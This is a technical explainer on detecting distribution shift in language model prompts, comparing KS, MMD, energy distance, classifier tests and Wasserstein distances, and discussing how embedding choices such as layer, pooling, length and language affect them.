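# Optimal transport and information geometry for detecting distribution shift in language model prompts

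## What a prompt monitor has to decide

Engineers test a large language model on one collection of prompts (the texts that users type in), then release it to people who may type something else. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of inputs the model was built or tested on and the distribution it now receives. A prompt monitor is a program that checks incoming prompts for such a shift. Optimal transport and information geometry are branches of mathematics that provide ways to measure how far apart two probability distributions are.

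Prompts shift in practice. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared samples of 1,000 English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of about a million queries to OpenAI models. Their main measure was MAUVE, a similarity score from 0 to 1 that is lower when two sets of texts differ more. Random splits of the data averaged 0.96, while earlier prompts compared with later ones averaged 0.54. Samples from different places scored only about 0.05, but stray non-English text may explain part of the gap, since one of the Paris prompts they print is in French. They consider smaller models with a dedicated user base, such as those for customer service, especially exposed to shift.

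A prompt monitor compares a current sample of recent prompts with a reference sample that defines normal use. It usually compares embeddings, the vectors that a neural network computes to represent texts, because distances between vectors are easy to calculate. The monitor's designers must choose the reference sample. Seegmiller and Preum used the prompts on which they had trained their models. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (Levit, Ledgard and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that instead uses live traffic as the reference and checks whether the offline test set is outdated, so an alarm is a reason to rewrite the tests.

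### A changed batch and an odd prompt

Suppose a model answers customers of an online shop, and 2% of the prompts in its reference sample are legal questions, such as whether a warranty covers a used item. After a product recall, the share rises to 12%. Each new legal question closely resembles ones in the reference sample, so a detector that examines prompts one at a time has no basis for flagging them. The change shows up only across a batch of prompts. At the old rate, a batch of 1,000 would contain about 20 legal questions, give or take four or five, but it now contains 120.

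A single prompt can also be unusual when the overall mix of prompts has barely changed. For example, the share of legal questions may stay at 2% while one customer among 5,000 asks the shop's model to draft an appeal in a child custody case. That prompt is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, meaning one that is unlikely under the reference distribution, and the model should probably decline it. No sensible batch test would detect it, since one prompt in 5,000 changes any proportion in the sample by at most 0.0002.

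Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, write a shifted distribution as a mixture, which makes the difference easy to see:

$$q = (1-\beta)\,p + \beta\,v$$

Here $p$ is the old distribution of inputs, $v$ is the distribution of the new material, and $\beta$ is the new material's share of traffic. During the recall, $\beta$ is about 0.1 and $v$ lies in a region that $p$ already covers. In the custody case, $\beta$ is 1 in 5,000 and $v$ lies where $p$ has almost no probability mass. A batch becomes easier to distinguish from old traffic as $\beta$ grows. A single prompt becomes easier to flag as $v$ moves away from $p$, regardless of $\beta$.

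Dadalto and colleagues treat single-example detection and distribution shift detection as different hypothesis tests, and judge single-example detection poorly suited to finding shifts. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) acknowledge that the batch framework in *Failing Loudly*, their widely used comparison of shift detectors on images, cannot be used to tell whether a given sample is in or out of distribution.

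A batch test can be built from single-input scores by scoring every prompt and comparing the scores from the two samples, as Dadalto and colleagues do. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, tried a version with image classifiers and found that single-instance methods can miss changes in a population. Their evidence is limited because they left out the strongest single-instance methods as too slow to run at that scale, and because they tested images rather than prompts. But with prompts too, such a test can detect only a change that alters the distribution of the scores. If warranty questions score much like delivery questions, a hundred extra warranty questions will barely change that distribution.

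In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use separate stages to judge each prompt and the whole stream. Their motivating example, which is close to the one here, is a shop assistant for orders and returns that receives requests outside its scope. A gate scores each prompt from the model's internal activations and rejects it if the score is above a threshold. They set the threshold on normal prompts so that the gate wrongly rejects no more than a chosen share of them. A second stage then tests whether the stream triggers rejections more often than normal traffic would. It keeps a running product that starts at 1, rises with each rejection and falls with each acceptance. With a normal rejection rate of 5% and a suspected rate of 20%, a rejection multiplies the product by 4 and an acceptance multiplies it by about 0.84. If the product reaches 20, the operator can declare a shift with at most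 a 5% chance of a false declaration, however often anyone checks. The stream test still depends on the gate, so a flood of warranty questions that the gate accepts would only make the product smaller.

### Changed questions and changed answers

Some changes do not affect the prompts. Suppose the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14. Customers still ask, in the same words and just as often, whether they can return a coat after three weeks, but the right answer has changed from yes to no. Statisticians call this concept drift, in which the relation between inputs and correct outputs changes while the inputs stay the same. The recall is a case of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer to each stays the same. A monitor that reads only prompts can detect covariate shift but not concept drift, whichever distance it uses.

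Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, add label shift, in which the mix of correct outputs changes but the inputs that go with each output look the same, as when flu cases rise and fall with the seasons. They write about clinical prediction and exclude language models, and label shift suits a classifier with a fixed list of diagnoses better than a model that writes free text. They also distinguish testing whether the data have changed from testing whether performance has dropped by more than a tolerable amount, and this distinction applies to language models too. Testing performance requires correct answers to compare against, which are slow and expensive to get, and avoiding this is much of the appeal of monitoring prompts alone. But some alarms will then concern harmless changes. For example,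 the recall may raise the share of questions that the model already answers well.

### How a two-sample test works

A two-sample test assesses whether two samples come from the same distribution. The null hypothesis is that they do. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) gives the procedure in four steps. First, the analyst picks a significance level $\alpha$, often 0.05. Second, the analyst computes a statistic, a number that grows as the samples look less alike. Third, the analyst computes the p-value, which is the probability of a statistic at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. Fourth, if the p-value is below $\alpha$, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis, and the monitor raises an alarm.

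Calculating the p-value requires knowing how the statistic varies when nothing has changed. A permutation test estimates this by pooling all the prompts, splitting them at random into two groups of the original sizes, recomputing the statistic, and repeating the process perhaps 999 times. If the null hypothesis is true, the real split into reference and current prompts is just another random split. If 9 of the 999 random splits match or exceed the observed value, the p-value is 10 in 1,000, counting the real split, or 0.01. The test assumes that the observations are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. Data ordered in time can break that assumption because prompts often arrive in runs, as when one customer rephrases the same complaint eight times.

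A test makes a type I error when it rejects a true null hypothesis, and $\alpha$ caps the probability of this. It makes a type II error when it accepts a false one, and its power is the probability of avoiding that error. Power rises with the size of the change and the number of prompts, so a p-value is a poor measure of how much has changed. With enough prompts, even a trivial shift produces a tiny p-value, while a test on a small batch can miss a serious shift.

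### False positives and AUROC

The false positive rate is the share of normal cases on which a detector raises an alarm. For a batch monitor, the cases are batches, and a daily test at $\alpha = 0.05$ will raise about 18 false alarms in a year without any shift. For a single-prompt detector, the cases are prompts, and most alarms can be false when out-of-scope prompts are rare. Suppose 100,000 prompts arrive in a day and 100 are out of scope. A detector that catches 95% of those, with a false positive rate of 5%, flags 95 prompts correctly and 4,995 wrongly, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

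A detector's false positive rate depends on its threshold. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random shifted case above a random normal one. Random scoring gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Many also report FPR@95, the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of the shifted cases.

AUROC and FPR@95 can disagree, as they did when Li and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from a mean in units of the data's spread in each direction. With film-review sentences as the normal traffic and text from unrelated tasks as the shift, the detector's AUROC was 0.999 and its FPR@95 was below 1%. On Banking77, a set of bank customers' questions that they divided into 38 normal intents and 39 shifted ones, the AUROC fell to 0.67 and the FPR@95 was 83%. On banking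 requests from another collection, CLINC150, the AUROC was better (0.80) but the FPR@95 was worse (96%). An operator who looked only at AUROC would expect the CLINC150 detector to be more usable than the Banking77 one, but at the FPR@95 threshold it would turn away nearly every legitimate customer. The legal questions in the running case are closer to the banking splits than to the film reviews.

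### The tests that geometric tools have to beat

*Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues, 2023) reviews 118 ways to compare two samples. Four of them are the natural baselines for a new prompt monitor, because they are well understood and free software exists for each.

The **Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test** works on one dimension. For each value $z$ it takes the share of each sample at or below $z$, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

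$$Z = \sup_z \left| F_P(z) - F_Q(z) \right|$$

An embedding has hundreds of coordinates, so the analyst runs one KS test on each. Running many tests raises the chance of a false alarm, and the Bonferroni correction compensates by dividing $\alpha$ by the number of tests. With 768 coordinates and $\alpha = 0.05$, a coordinate counts as shifted only if its p-value is below 0.000065.

The correction makes the recall in the example much harder to detect. With 1,000 prompts in each sample, a single coordinate tested alone would need a gap of about 0.06, but after the correction it needs about 0.10. A rise in legal questions from 2% to 12% can produce a true gap of at most 0.10 on any coordinate, and only if that coordinate separates legal questions perfectly from all others, so the test could easily miss the recall. Compressing the embeddings first reduces this problem. Rabanser and colleagues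 reduced their images to 32 dimensions for several of their detectors, and doing the same here would lower the required gap to about 0.085. Whatever correction is used, separate tests cannot detect a change in which two coordinates each keep the same distribution of values but begin to rise and fall together.

**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares whole vectors. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define its square, for a similarity function $k$ known as a kernel, as

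$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(X,X')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y,Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X,Y)]$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the reference distribution, $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from the current one, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The formula adds the average similarity within each sample and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If the distributions are the same, the terms cancel.

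The kernel determines which differences MMD can detect. A polynomial kernel of degree two cannot separate distributions that have the same mean and variance but different tail weights. With the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/\sigma}$, MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical. This kernel needs a bandwidth $\sigma$, which sets how close two embeddings must be to count as similar. A very small $\sigma$ makes every prompt similar only to itself, and a very large one makes all prompts similar to each other. Rabanser and colleagues follow the common rule of setting $\sigma$ to the median distance between points in the pooled data. Ordinary prompts largely determine that median, so it may not suit a small cluster of legal questions.

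The other difficulty is the amount of computation. MMD in this form compares every pair of points, so two samples of 10,000 prompts require about 200 million comparisons before any shuffling for the p-value. Rabanser and colleagues stopped at 1,000 target samples for this reason. Gretton and colleagues give a version whose computation grows only linearly with the number of prompts, but it needs more data to reach the same power.

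**Energy distance** has nearly the same form, with plain distance in place of similarity and the signs reversed. Rizzo and Székely (2016), in *Energy distance*, give its square as

$$D^2(P,Q) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

The energy distance is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it has no bandwidth to tune. Squaring the distances inside its averages would leave a quantity that depends only on the means, so a current sample with the same mean and twice the spread would pass as normal. The p-value usually comes from a permutation test.

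In a **classifier two-sample test**, the analyst labels reference prompts 0 and current prompts 1, shuffles them, trains a classifier on part of the data to predict the label, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two distributions are identical, the prompts carry no information about the labels, and the accuracy should be near one half. The number of correct guesses then has the same distribution as the number of heads in fair coin tosses, which gives a p-value directly.

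In the recall example, a classifier that had learned to recognize legal questions perfectly, and guessed "current" for those and "reference" for everything else, would be right only 55% of the time. That accuracy would be weak evidence of a shift on 100 held-out prompts, with a p-value of about 0.16, but strong evidence on 1,000, with a p-value below 0.001. *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing* (2023) warns against confusing accuracy with p-value. If the classifier has learned the distinction, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula gives a 41% chance of detecting such a shift with 200 held-out prompts and a 94% chance with 1,000. But the classifier may not have learned it, and a poor classifier will miss a real shift. Using more prompts for training leaves fewer for testing.

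The classifier helps someone investigate an alarm. Rabanser and colleagues rank inputs by how confidently their classifier assigns them to the new data, and show the top of the list to a person. For the shop, that list would be full of warranty questions. The method is also closely related to MMD. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) contains a proof that the accuracy test is equivalent to an MMD test with a kernel built from the trained classifier.

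### Transport and information geometry

Optimal transport treats each sample as a quantity of earth spread over the space of embeddings. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the earth must move to turn one distribution into the other. During the recall, about a tenth of the earth has to move from the region of ordinary shopping questions to the region of legal ones, so the Wasserstein distance is roughly a tenth of the distance between those regions. It would have been larger if the new prompts had been about child custody, which lies further away. The accuracy of a good classifier would barely differ between these cases, because it depends on how well the samples separate rather than how far apart they are. Optimal transport adds this sensitivity to distance, which is useful only if distances between embeddings correspond to differences that matter to the operator. Gretton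 and colleagues place the basic Wasserstein distance, also called the earth-mover's distance, in the same mathematical family as the KS statistic and MMD, which are standard tests.

Information geometry measures a change by how easily data would reveal it. For example, a rise in the share of legal questions from 2% to 4% is easier to detect than a rise from 50% to 52%. In a sample of 1,000 prompts, the first rise is more than four times its usual sampling error, while the second is only slightly larger than its own, so the first counts as the longer step. The Fisher information metric assigns such lengths to small steps within a family of probability distributions, and the Fisher-Rao distance is the length of the shortest path between two members of the family. The analyst has to choose the family beforehand, such as the bell-shaped normal distributions, and fit one member to each sample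 of embeddings. If the recall adds a small, separate cluster of legal questions, a single normal distribution can represent it only as a slight shift in the center and a slight change in spread.

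## Choosing how to represent the prompts

A distance between two samples can reflect only differences that the embeddings preserve. If an embedding model maps two prompts to the same vector, no test on the embeddings can tell them apart. Embeddings can also differ because of properties the operator considers unimportant, such as prompt length, and these differences will affect the distance too.

### A separate encoder or the model's own states

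A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each, which it updates layer by layer. These vectors are called hidden states. A monitor can collect them from the deployed model or run the prompts through a separate sentence encoder, a smaller network trained to place texts of similar meaning close together.

Seegmiller and Preum used the hidden states of the models they were studying because an outside encoder would have added its own biases. The drawback is that these hidden states can change when engineers update the model. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026), a paper on safety classifiers, points out that systems built on embeddings usually assume that a text keeps nearly the same embedding after an update. A monitor that stores the embeddings of its reference sample makes the same assumption, so its operator has to embed the sample again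 after each update, or the update will look like a shift in the prompts.

Hidden states can also point in very similar directions, even for unrelated texts. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, measured the cosine similarity of random pairs of Reddit comments, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was 0.92 with DeBERTa-v3, a language model not trained to compare sentences, but 0.11 with the sentence encoder mpnet and 0.52 with another, BGE. An average of 0.92 for random pairs leaves little room for cosine similarity to reflect differences in meaning.

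In *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, an early comparison of embeddings for drift monitoring, Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023) used newsgroup posts, online comments and food reviews. They sorted the reference texts into 10 clusters and compared the share of reference texts in each cluster with the share of new texts. They created drift in the posts and comments by over- or undersampling chosen categories, and compared reviews from 2006 and 2007 with those from later years.

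The study reduced all six embeddings to 300 dimensions. Word2Vec, which gives each word one fixed vector, responded poorly to drift throughout. TF-IDF, a weighted word count, and BERT, a language model from 2018, did well in some cases and badly in others. The Universal Sentence Encoder and two OpenAI embedding models, Ada-001 and Ada-002, all did well, and none was consistently the best. The study measured how strongly the score rose with drift, but not how often each embedding would cause a false alarm. All six are now old, and there appears to be no newer comparison of this kind on prompts.

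### Which layer

The final layer is the usual choice, but training adapts it to predicting the next token. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 embedding tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. An intermediate layer beat the final one in nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle.

Embeddings do well on those tasks if they group texts by meaning, but that grouping may not reveal a shift. The closest evidence for OOD detection comes from image classifiers. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that different shifts tend to produce the strongest response in different layers. In language models, *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that the best layer for detecting false statements was always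 an intermediate one, but which one varied with the dataset and the model.

Finding the best layer therefore takes examples of the shift, but a monitor is supposed to catch shifts that nobody has seen yet. In the online shop from the running example, engineers could at least simulate a shift by adding legal questions to ordinary prompts until legal questions make up 12% of the total, then see which layers show the change. If they then monitor two layers, they need to correct for running two tests.

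### Last token, average or cloud

A prompt of 50 tokens has 50 vectors in each layer, but most tests need one vector per prompt. In a model that processes text from left to right, only the last token's vector can contain information from the whole prompt, so it is a natural summary. The common alternative is mean pooling, which averages all the token vectors. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that averages matched an image model's embeddings of related pictures better than any single token's vector did, but it averaged over tokens the model had generated, not over prompt tokens.

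Averaging can erase a difference completely. The Wasserstein-2 distance treats each text as a cloud of token vectors with equal weights, and is defined as

$$W_2(\mu,\nu) = \Big(\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim\pi}\,\lVert X-Y\rVert^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all the ways of matching the mass of cloud $\mu$ to the mass of cloud $\nu$. Suppose one text has token vectors at −1 and +1 on a line, and another has them at −3 and +3. Both averages are 0, so after mean pooling the texts are identical. The cheapest matching sends −1 to −3 and +1 to +3. Each move covers a distance of 2, the average squared distance is 4, and the Wasserstein-2 distance is 2.

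Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how often this happens in practice. They approximated each text's token vectors by a normal distribution, for which the squared Wasserstein-2 distance splits into a part for the means and a part for the spreads. On a line, with means $m_1, m_2$ and standard deviations $s_1, s_2$, it is

$$W_2^2 = (m_1-m_2)^2 + (s_1-s_2)^2$$

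In the example this gives 0 + (1 − 3)² = 4, which comes entirely from the part that averaging discards. Hara and colleagues built a score from 0 to 1 that is high when two texts have similar means but different spreads, and computed it for 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts. BERT averaged 0.396, while GTE, a sentence encoder built from BERT, averaged 0.018. GTE places the tokens of a text close together, so their mean represents them well. Seven of the eight sentence encoders they tested scored lower than the models they were built from. The exception was all-MiniLM-L12-v2, whose score rose from 0.242 to 0.313. Mean pooling looks fairly safe with most sentence encoders and riskier with the raw states of a model like BERT.

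The information lost by averaging token vectors can matter more when the task is to flag a single odd prompt. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) tested how well detectors could recognize CNN and Daily Mail articles when the model had been trained to summarize news from another source. The Mahalanobis distance on averaged token vectors had an AUROC of 0.69, while the paper's own method reached 0.97. That method learns both how much weight to give each token and which directions to measure along, so the token weights may not account for the whole gain. On a translation task the improvement was small, with the FPR@95 falling from 77% to 70%.

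Keeping the whole cloud of token vectors avoids that loss but takes more computation, since a thousand prompts of 50 tokens become 50,000 vectors. If the analyst pools all the tokens in a sample, a prompt of 500 tokens counts as much as 25 prompts of 20 tokens, and the information about which tokens occurred together is lost. Treating each prompt as its own cloud preserves that information, but comparing each pair of prompts then requires solving a small transport problem.

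### Scaling to unit length

Analysts often divide each embedding by its length, so that every vector has length 1. The squared Euclidean distance between two such vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so both measures rank pairs from most to least similar in the same order. After this scaling, a shift that changes only the lengths of the embeddings can't be detected, because vectors such as (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8).

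Centering, or subtracting an average vector, is a common remedy for embeddings that all point in much the same direction. It leaves every distance unchanged if the analyst subtracts the same vector from both samples, but subtracting each sample's own mean would erase any shift in the mean. Centering and then rescaling each vector to unit length is riskier because it discards how far each prompt lies from the average. Two prompts that lie 0.1 from the average on opposite sides end up 2 apart, as do two that lie 0.9 from it on opposite sides.

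Liu and Shu showed that centering and rescaling embeddings can reverse a real result. They reanalyzed 293 short stories from an earlier experiment, in which writers who received an idea from an AI produced stories more similar to one another than those of unaided writers. This effect appeared under all three of their embedding models but changed sign under all three after centering and rescaling. The AI-assisted stories lay closer to the overall average, and rescaling enlarged the small differences that remained after centering.

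### Reducing the dimension

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the data vary most and drops the rest. Later tests then need less computation and a less strict Bonferroni correction. But a direction that varies little in the reference sample can still be the one that shifts. In the shop, a group of legal questions that makes up a share $s$ of the prompts and lies at a distance $d$ from the others adds $s(1-s)d^2$ to the variance. This contribution grows from about $0.02d^2$ when the share is 2% to about $0.11d^2$ when it is 12%. A PCA fitted before the recall might therefore discard the direction in which the prompts later shift.

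Sodar and Sekseria (2023), in *Detecting Covariate Drift in Text Data Using Document Embeddings and Dimensionality Reduction*, tested the effect on news articles. Their reference sample was 15,000 articles with no sports news. They compared it with samples of 5,000 articles containing from zero to 100% sports news, with five samples at each level. The average p-values at the two lowest levels were as follows.

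| Representation | KS, no sports | MMD, no sports | KS, 10% sports | MMD, 10% sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, reduced | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Doc2Vec | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Doc2Vec with PCA | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BERT with PCA | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Sodar and Sekseria conclude that PCA made little difference. But for BERT, the p-values were zero even at the smallest shift they tried, so the experiment could not reveal a modest loss of power. For Doc2Vec, an older method that learns a vector for each document, the KS p-value at 10% sports rose from 0.01 to 0.05 with PCA, which is weak evidence of such a loss.

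The columns without sports are more informative. With no shift, MMD p-values should average about 0.5, as BERT's roughly did. TF-IDF gave a false alarm, and Doc2Vec nearly did too. One possible cause is that both methods learn from a collection of texts and may represent those texts differently from new ones. An operator can guard against this by fitting any such step, including PCA, on prompts that belong to neither sample.

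Gupta and colleagues shortened embeddings by keeping a random subset of coordinates. Sensitivity to drift leveled off at around 256 coordinates, even for Ada-002, which has 1,536. They note that using a fixed 10 clusters might explain the plateau, since a summary that coarse may not benefit from more detail.

### When length, language or a template dominates

Liu and Shu cut each of 20,000 Reddit comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words, so that only the length varied. The average cosine similarity among the comments rose with length from 0.904 to 0.968 under DeBERTa and from 0.452 to 0.612 under BGE. It stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 under mpnet, with no clear pattern.

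These figures measure similarity within a sample, but they also give a lower bound on the distance between samples. In a large sample of unit vectors, the average cosine is almost exactly the squared length of the average vector. Under BGE, that length therefore grew from 0.67 to 0.78 between the 10-word and 150-word versions. Shifting a sample's average by 0.11 requires moving its points at least 0.11 on average, so the Wasserstein distance between the two versions is at least 0.11. Two random comments lie about 0.98 apart under BGE. If legal questions lie that far from ordinary shopping questions, the recall, which moves a tenth of the prompts, would produce a distance of about 0.1. A change from 10 words to 150 is extreme, but it can produce as large a distance as the recall without any change of subject.

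Smaller changes in length can also affect measured similarity. After ChatGPT's release, the average answer grew from 103 to 109 words on one technical question-and-answer site and from 95 to 110 on another. Similarity measured with DeBERTa jumped by about 1.6 times its usual month-to-month variation, and the changes in length alone were enough to explain the jump.

Not every encoder behaves this way. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) found no embedding coordinate that correlated strongly with text length, although weak correlations in hundreds of coordinates can add up. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) reports that embeddings move closer together as texts get longer, mostly when the texts mix several topics. A long prompt about a refund, a delivery and a complaint should therefore be affected more than a long prompt about one coat.

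Seegmiller and Preum read 30 pairs of earlier and later real prompts and found that the later ones tended to be longer and to include more instructions about format. Some of the shift they measured over time may therefore reflect length, especially since they averaged hidden states instead of using a sentence encoder.

A new language can have an even larger effect. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) combined a safety classifier with a Mahalanobis detector and set the threshold so that the combined monitor flagged 1% of normal safe conversations. The monitor flagged 98.4% of safe conversations they had translated into Swahili, but only 64.7% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The classifier alone flagged none of the Swahili conversations. Adding 20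 Swahili examples to the detector's reference data cut the false alarms to 7.6%, with no loss in the average detection of unsafe conversations.

Sometimes an alarm about language is useful. Gupta and colleagues describe a monitor on a design website's search bar that detected a lasting rise in drift in its fifth week. Most of the rise came from one cluster of gibberish and non-English queries, and the cause was a change in how the company's own software processed them.

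A template that adds the same instructions to every prompt can distort the embeddings. Suppose the shop puts 200 tokens of instructions before a customer's 20-token question. In a model that processes tokens from left to right, the vectors for the instructions are the same every time, because the question comes later. They make up 200 of the 220 vectors in the average, which shrinks the differences between questions of this length to one eleventh of their size. If an engineer rewrites the instructions, every embedding moves at once. Averaging only the vectors for the customer's tokens prevents the dilution, but the rewritten instructions can still affect those vectors, so the operator should also embed the reference prompts again with the new instructions. With a separate encoder, the operator can leave the instructions out.

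Customers also use templates. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often sent variations of one prompt. A shared opening may have a particularly large effect on the embeddings of such prompts, because Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) found in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* that changes at the start of a text altered its embedding more than changes at the end.

### Checking for these effects

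Before deployment, an operator can repeat the truncation experiment on the shop's own prompts and avoid encoders that are highly sensitive to truncation. After an alarm, the first step is to compare the two samples' lengths, languages and most common openings, which needs no embeddings.

Liu and Shu propose a placebo test that shows how much of a result could come from length alone. They applied it to an earlier finding that conservative Reddit users' comments had become more alike after ChatGPT's release, relative to those of liberal users. When they replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length from the pooled data and recomputed their measure, the placebo reproduced 81% of the effect. To apply the test to a prompt monitor, the operator would replace each current prompt with a reference prompt of similar length, drawn from a set kept apart from the main reference sample,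 and measure the distance again. If the distance barely falls, length alone could explain the alarm. The operator can test for language in the same way by matching prompts on language, as long as the reference prompts include the languages in question.

The operator can also group prompts into bands by length, compute the distance within each band, and average the results. When Liu and Shu used five bands, with cuts at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words, the apparent difference between conservative and liberal users was no longer statistically significant under any of their three embedding models. They found banding more reliable than deleting the leading principal component, because length also affected other components. A shift that vanishes within the bands may still deserve attention. For example, if customers have begun pasting whole order histories into their questions, the model may handle the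 longer prompts worse.

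## Computing a transport distance between two sets of prompts

The Wasserstein distance between two sets of prompt embeddings is the cost of the cheapest coupling, which is a plan for moving the mass of one set onto the other. A coupling lists how much mass travels from each point $x$ of the reference distribution $\mu$ to each point $y$ of the current distribution $\nu$, and it must use up all of $\mu$ and produce exactly $\nu$. Viehmann (2021), in *Partial Wasserstein and Maximum Mean Discrepancy distances*, a paper on monitoring machine learning models, defines the $p$-Wasserstein distance as

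$$W_p(\mu,\nu) = \Big(\inf_{P\in U(\mu,\nu)} \int d(x,y)^p \, dP(x,y)\Big)^{1/p}$$

where $U(\mu,\nu)$ is the set of all couplings and $d$ is the distance between two points. A larger $p$ gives long moves more weight. For the recall at the online shop, which moves a tenth of the prompts a distance $D$, $W_1 = 0.1D$ but $W_2 = \sqrt{0.1D^2}$, or about $0.32D$.

For two finite samples, finding the best coupling is a linear program, which means minimizing a weighted sum under linear constraints. With $n$ reference prompts $x_i$, $m$ current prompts $y_j$ and a table of costs $C_{ij} = d(x_i,y_j)^p$, the program is

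$$W_p^p = \min_{P_{ij}\ge 0} \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}P_{ij} \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j P_{ij} = \tfrac1n, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = \tfrac1m$$

The constraints ensure that all the mass leaves each reference prompt and that each current prompt receives its full share. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) proves that if the samples are the same size, some optimal plan pairs each reference prompt with exactly one current prompt. If the sizes differ, the plan may have to split a prompt's mass, but some optimal plan uses at most $n+m-1$ of the possible pairs. For 5,000 reference prompts and 1,000 current ones, that is at most 5,999 pairs out of 5 million.

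Viehmann points out that the transport plan divides the distance into the contributions of individual points, so an operator can rank the current prompts by how far their mass has traveled. After the recall, with 1,000 prompts in each sample, about 20 of the 120 legal questions would pair with legal questions a short distance away in the reference sample. The other 100 or so would pair with ordinary questions and rank at the top. Small differences in distance determine which 100 these are, so a legal question that ranks lower is not necessarily more normal than the ones at the top.

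### One dimension by hand

An analyst can compute the transport distance between one-dimensional samples without a linear program by sorting both samples and matching them in order. Peyré shows that this matching is optimal for any $p \ge 1$. Suppose the reference values are 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the current values are 0, 1, 2 and 4. Three of the matched pairs are equal and the fourth differs by 1, so $W_1 = 1/4 = 0.25$. If the last current value is 7 instead of 4, the fourth pair differs by 4, and $W_1 = 1$.

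The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves, which is 0.25 in both cases because one value out of four has moved. On a line, $W_1$ is the area between the curves, so it also depends on how far the value has moved. The gap extends from 3 to 4 in the first case and from 3 to 7 in the second.

Because of this sensitivity, one extreme value can dominate the distance. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 limits this effect. No two points can then be more than 2 apart, so replacing one prompt in a sample of 1,000 changes $W_1$ by at most 0.002.

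### Four versions for many dimensions

Computing the exact distance requires solving the linear program. Standard solvers take time roughly proportional to the cube of the sample size, so ten times as many prompts can take a thousand times as long. Two samples of 10,000 prompts also require a table of 100 million distances. A permutation test can reuse the distances between prompts, but it has to solve a new program for every shuffle.

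**Entropy-regularized** transport adds a penalty that favors spreading the mass over many pairs:

$$\min_{P}\ \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}P_{ij} + \varepsilon \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\log(nm\,P_{ij})$$

The penalty is zero when every pair carries the same mass, and $\varepsilon$ sets its weight. To find the solution, Sinkhorn's algorithm starts from a table with entries $e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}$. It rescales each row to sum to $1/n$, then each column to sum to $1/m$, and repeats until both hold. Each pass takes on the order of $nm$ operations. Convergence can still be slow. Viehmann found the plain algorithm impractical on a variant of the problem that matches only part of the reference sample.

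The penalty spreads each point's mass over more destinations. For example, if two identical samples each have one point at 0 and one at 1, and the cost is distance, the exact plan moves nothing. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the regularized plan sends 27% of the mass to the other point, so its transport cost is 0.27. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the cost is below 0.0001. The Sinkhorn divergence corrects this by subtracting half of each sample's regularized cost to itself, which gives zero for identical samples.

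As $\varepsilon$ grows, the plan approaches an even spread over all pairs, and the Sinkhorn divergence approaches

$$\mathbb{E}\,c(X,Y) - \tfrac12\mathbb{E}\,c(X,X') - \tfrac12\mathbb{E}\,c(Y,Y')$$

where $c$ is the cost. With plain distance as the cost, this is half the squared energy distance, which is also an MMD with negative distance as its kernel. With squared distance it is only the squared difference between the two means. An analyst who sets $\varepsilon$ very high has therefore built a standard test, and possibly a weak one, by an expensive route. The plan also stops being informative, because Viehmann's ranking of prompts by their contribution needs sharp matches.

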